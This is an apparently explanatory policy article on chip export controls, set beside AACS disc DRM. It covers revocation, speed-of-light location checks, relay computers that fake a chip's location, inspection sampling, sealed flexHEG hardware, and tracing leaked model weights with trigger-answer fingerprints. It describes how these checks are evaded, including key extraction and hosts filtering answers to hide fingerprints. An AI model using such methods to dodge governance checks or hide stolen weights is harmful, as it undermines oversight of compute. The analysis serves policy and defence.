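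A revoked chip can also keep running a model it has already unlocked, for as long as the hardware lasts, if the operator has kept a decrypted copy. The developer can still withhold the next version, which is useful as long as models improve quickly, much as a studio cares most about a film's first weeks.

### When a whole generation has the same flaw

The authority can revoke a generation of four million chips with one or two entries if the chips have neighboring places in the tree. But those chips would be worth about $150 billion at the price in the Russian smuggling case, and most would belong to innocent owners. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists this among several severe unsolved problems of on-chip verification and warns that a flaw in the security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

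An authority in this position would be under heavy pressure to do nothing. CyberLink faced the same choice with PowerDVD, on a far smaller scale, and kept accepting machines with known weaknesses.

Such flaws are likely enough to plan for. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, and showed that forged statements from such servers could also undermine the protection of AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs. Intel and AMD responded that they do not design their products to resist physical attacks of this kind. That may be reasonable when a cloud company guards its own building, but it offers little reassurance when the building's owner is the suspect.

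*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear whether current AI accelerators can protect their private keys against physical attack. According to the paper, firmware licenses are very unlikely to withstand attacks by a state, though cameras and other means of revealing tampering might make up for this weakness.

Petrie was more hopeful, because attackers might need expensive equipment and find it hard to repeat the attack reliably on thousands of chips. But labor costs alone might not deter them. If removing a limiter took eight hours of skilled work per chip, 10,000 chips would take 80,000 hours, or 40 people working for a year. At $100 an hour, that is $8 million, about 2% of what the chips are worth. The attack would become expensive only if it often destroyed the chip. Destroying one chip in ten would cost another $37 million, which a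 determined government might also accept.

### Slow detection

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the export-control agency cannot reliably tell where chips end up after the first sale. Investigators have mostly learned of smuggling from informants, journalists and paperwork, often long afterward. In 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, to encourage informants. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants would receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, and that the agency would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

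Daily attestation could shorten this considerably, because a stolen chip that stops reporting leaves a gap in the records. But chips also stop reporting when they break, when a server is down for repair or when an operator disconnects a site for security. If one chip in a thousand were offline for an innocent reason each day, a fleet of 16.8 million would produce about 17,000 false alarms a day. Huizenga's text gives companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before they have to report a failure, which is sensible but also gives smugglers time.

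The legal timetable is slower than AACS LA's response to its first leak, which took 146 days to produce discs with new keys. If the defense bill became law in December 2026 on the June terms, Commerce would have until December 2027 to introduce basic checks and up to four years from enactment to require stronger ones, though it could move faster. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the first deadline was 180 days in the original bill of May 2025. Rehman, who has no legal background, blames industry pressure for the change but gives no direct evidence.

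### One chip that answers for others

The most common proposal for locating chips relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a trusted server, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip from a known place. The chip signs an answer with its private key, and the server measures how long the answer takes to arrive.

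Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a landmark's message within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometers away. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, because Shenzhen is some 2,500 kilometers away and the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the landmarks have to be fairly near the chips. Otherwise a chip in the right country may answer too slowly to prove it is there.

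This measures the location of the private key. If someone has extracted the key, a small computer left behind in Malaysia can answer every message while the accelerator runs in Shenzhen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that smugglers can deceive software-based checks, but argues that the checks are still a cheap and powerful deterrent because a large data center would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That argument is reasonable if each chip has its own key and attackers have to extract the keys one at a time, but it fails if a flaw in the maker's software exposes the keys of a whole generation of chips.

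In a second kind of relay, an uncompromised chip in an approved data center does the computing for a customer anywhere in the world. The chip will pass every location and attestation check. AACS had a similar problem with servers that handed out title keys from an unrevoked player.

The US government has dealt with this through rules about customers. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for certain shipments to foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to companies based in countries such as China. An operator can also need a license if it starts serving such a company with chips it already has. Enforcing the rule depends on knowing who the customer really is, which no key in the chip can reveal.

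### Where chips are easier to control than players

Breaking one disc player was enough to give everyone decrypted copies, but breaking the limiter on one accelerator unlocks only that accelerator. Someone who wants the computing power of 10,000 chips has to break or smuggle 10,000 of them. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, though it doesn't apply to protected model weights, where a single leak can make them available to everyone.

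Chips are also few and expensive. A unique identity and a record of the buyer add almost nothing to the price of a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The June text allows Commerce to keep a register of exported chips, with the location and current user of each, but doesn't require it to. Rehman argued that it should.

Knowing who bought a chip helps less when the buyer is helping to divert it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed was already facing allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China when the US press linked one of its former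 executives to Chinese intelligence. If the allegations are true, a license server would have kept renewing Megaspeed's licenses, because the requests would have come from the registered owner.

Inspectors can visit data centers, whereas AACS LA could not inspect players in people's homes. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found network location checks more cost-effective than inspections. It recommended combining the checks with a small number of physical inspections.

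Checking a small number of chips can be enough. Suppose a data center has registered 10,000 chips and secretly sent 500 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, picked at random by serial number, has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. With 90 chips, the chance is 99%. This assumes that the operator can't prepare for the visit. Rehman noted that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which operators could anticipate, and wanted random or short-notice ones, as in nuclear inspections.

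Inspections are also the main option for sites with no internet connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the bill would not force such sites online because they could be inspected instead.

A network link makes chips easier to revoke as well as to find. A player received new revocations when its owner bought a new film, whereas a connected chip can receive them daily. In large training runs, chips could also enforce revocation on each other, because these runs need thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes encrypted cluster formation among its components. If every chip connected only to chips with valid certificates, each chip's neighbors would act as the verifier and reject it once it was revoked. Smugglers could still connect chips to one another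 if all of them had the same outdated revocation list, so the list would need an expiry date.

### Sealed hardware and the fear of a kill switch

The most ambitious answer to disabled limiters is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it for ARIA, a British research funding agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it, the maker seals the accelerator in a tamper-proof box with a small second processor that watches its instructions and data transfers. The second processor can enforce a limit, or prove to an outsider that the chip kept to it, without revealing the owner's data.

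FlexHEGs are still a concept. They would move the limiter from firmware, which the owner can study freely, into a box that the owner has to open. Someone who could open the box without leaving traces would be in the same position as an attacker who has broken a player, so the proposal depends on the same unsolved hardware problems as on-chip verification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* therefore recommends also working on offline licensing now, because offline licensing could reduce risks sooner.

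One argument against chip controls is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia hadn't confirmed his account. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, which makes it hard to argue that checking a chip's location is infeasible, at least when the operator cooperates. The decision doesn't show whether the check would work against an operator who attacks it.

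The second argument concerns control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware," and replies that the act explicitly forbids such mechanisms. This slightly overstates the June text, which says that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or to limit its other enforcement powers. The act therefore doesn't require kill switches, but it doesn't ban them either.

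Nvidia's objection is stronger against licensing, since any scheme that can switch off smuggled chips can also switch off legitimate ones. A government could use it in a trade dispute, and a fault in the license server could stop data centers on several continents. An attacker who stole the server's signing key could issue licenses to every smuggler. AACS faced a milder risk, because a mistaken revocation would have kept some people from watching new films. Longer licenses reduce the damage from a fault or a dispute, but they let a thief use a stolen chip for longer.

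Proponents base their case on what a chip can do in the wrong hands. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators could one day respond to chips in forbidden places by "remotely locking down chips or throttling certain capabilities". Without some such response, a government that finds a smuggled chip can only turn to diplomacy, prosecute, or refuse to sell more. These tools may work against a company that wants to keep buying, but they do little about chips that have already reached a military laboratory.

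### Tracing a cloned identity

In AACS, the hard part of tracing was finding out which player an attacker had broken. Attestation removes most of this difficulty because each statement is signed with a single chip's key. A forged statement therefore shows which chip's key the attacker has, and the authority doesn't need to test groups of suspects as it would with a cloned player. If it has a register of buyers, it can then look up the company that bought the chip.

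The authority first has to notice that the statement is a forgery, since a stolen key produces perfectly valid signatures. It can look for contradictions:

- If landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and Frankfurt challenge the same identity at the same moment and both get an answer within 5 milliseconds, two devices must hold the key.
- An identity that ten machines share will use up licenses ten times as fast as one chip can work.
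- An inspector may find that a chip is missing from the place where its key still answers.

A careful attacker avoids the first two by using each key in only one place. The computer left in Malaysia responds to checks using one accelerator's key, while the accelerator itself runs in Shenzhen and never authenticates. Only a visit to the data center would expose the deception.

Once the authority finds the stolen key, it can revoke its certificate without harming any other owner. The attacker then needs a key from another chip. Attackers can prepare for this by collecting keys in advance, as SlySoft did with its spare player, but each new key requires another chip.

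### Marks in model weights

Attestation keys can't help trace a leaked model. If all approved chips unlock the same weights, a published copy can't be traced to a particular chip, just as a published title key can't be traced to a particular player. A developer who wants to identify the source of a leak has to give different customers different copies, as AACS did with sequence keys.

Tracing a leaked copy is much easier with models than with films, because a developer sends weights to a limited number of customers over a network and can alter each copy separately. The usual method is to fingerprint the model by training it, before release, to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspicious service later gives that answer, it is probably running a copy of the model. Using different sets of questions for different customers would show whose copy it was.

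Nasery, Hayase and colleagues inserted 24,576 fingerprints into a model with eight billion parameters without reducing its usefulness (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025). Most earlier methods could insert a few hundred at most. The fingerprints survived further training on ordinary data.

That number would be more than enough to identify a single leaker. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers and gives each copy a random half of the available fingerprints. An innocent customer's copy has a one-half chance of containing any particular fingerprint, so if 30 fingerprints are found in a leaked model, the chance that any innocent customer's copy contains all 30 is about one in a million.

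Customers who pool their copies are harder to catch. They can ask every copy the same question and suppress any answer on which the copies differ, which leaves only the fingerprints that all the copies share. Two colluders share a quarter of the total, and each additional colluder halves that number. To have 30 fingerprints left after nine customers collude, the developer needs about 15,000. Ten customers would require about 31,000, more than Nasery and colleagues inserted.

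These figures assume that one customer acting alone can't remove the marks, and later work casts doubt on this. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested ten recent fingerprinting schemes against a host trying to hide a stolen model, and bypassed all ten while keeping the model useful. Earlier tests had mostly covered changes that weren't meant to remove the marks, such as further training by someone who doesn't know about them.

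A thief who hosts a stolen model on a private server has an advantage that film pirates lacked, because the thief controls every answer and can filter out odd ones. A leaked film shows its watermarks to everyone who watches it. The developer has the best chance of tracing the leak when the thief posts the weights themselves, because the developer can then run the copy without a filter and compare its weights with those sent to each customer.
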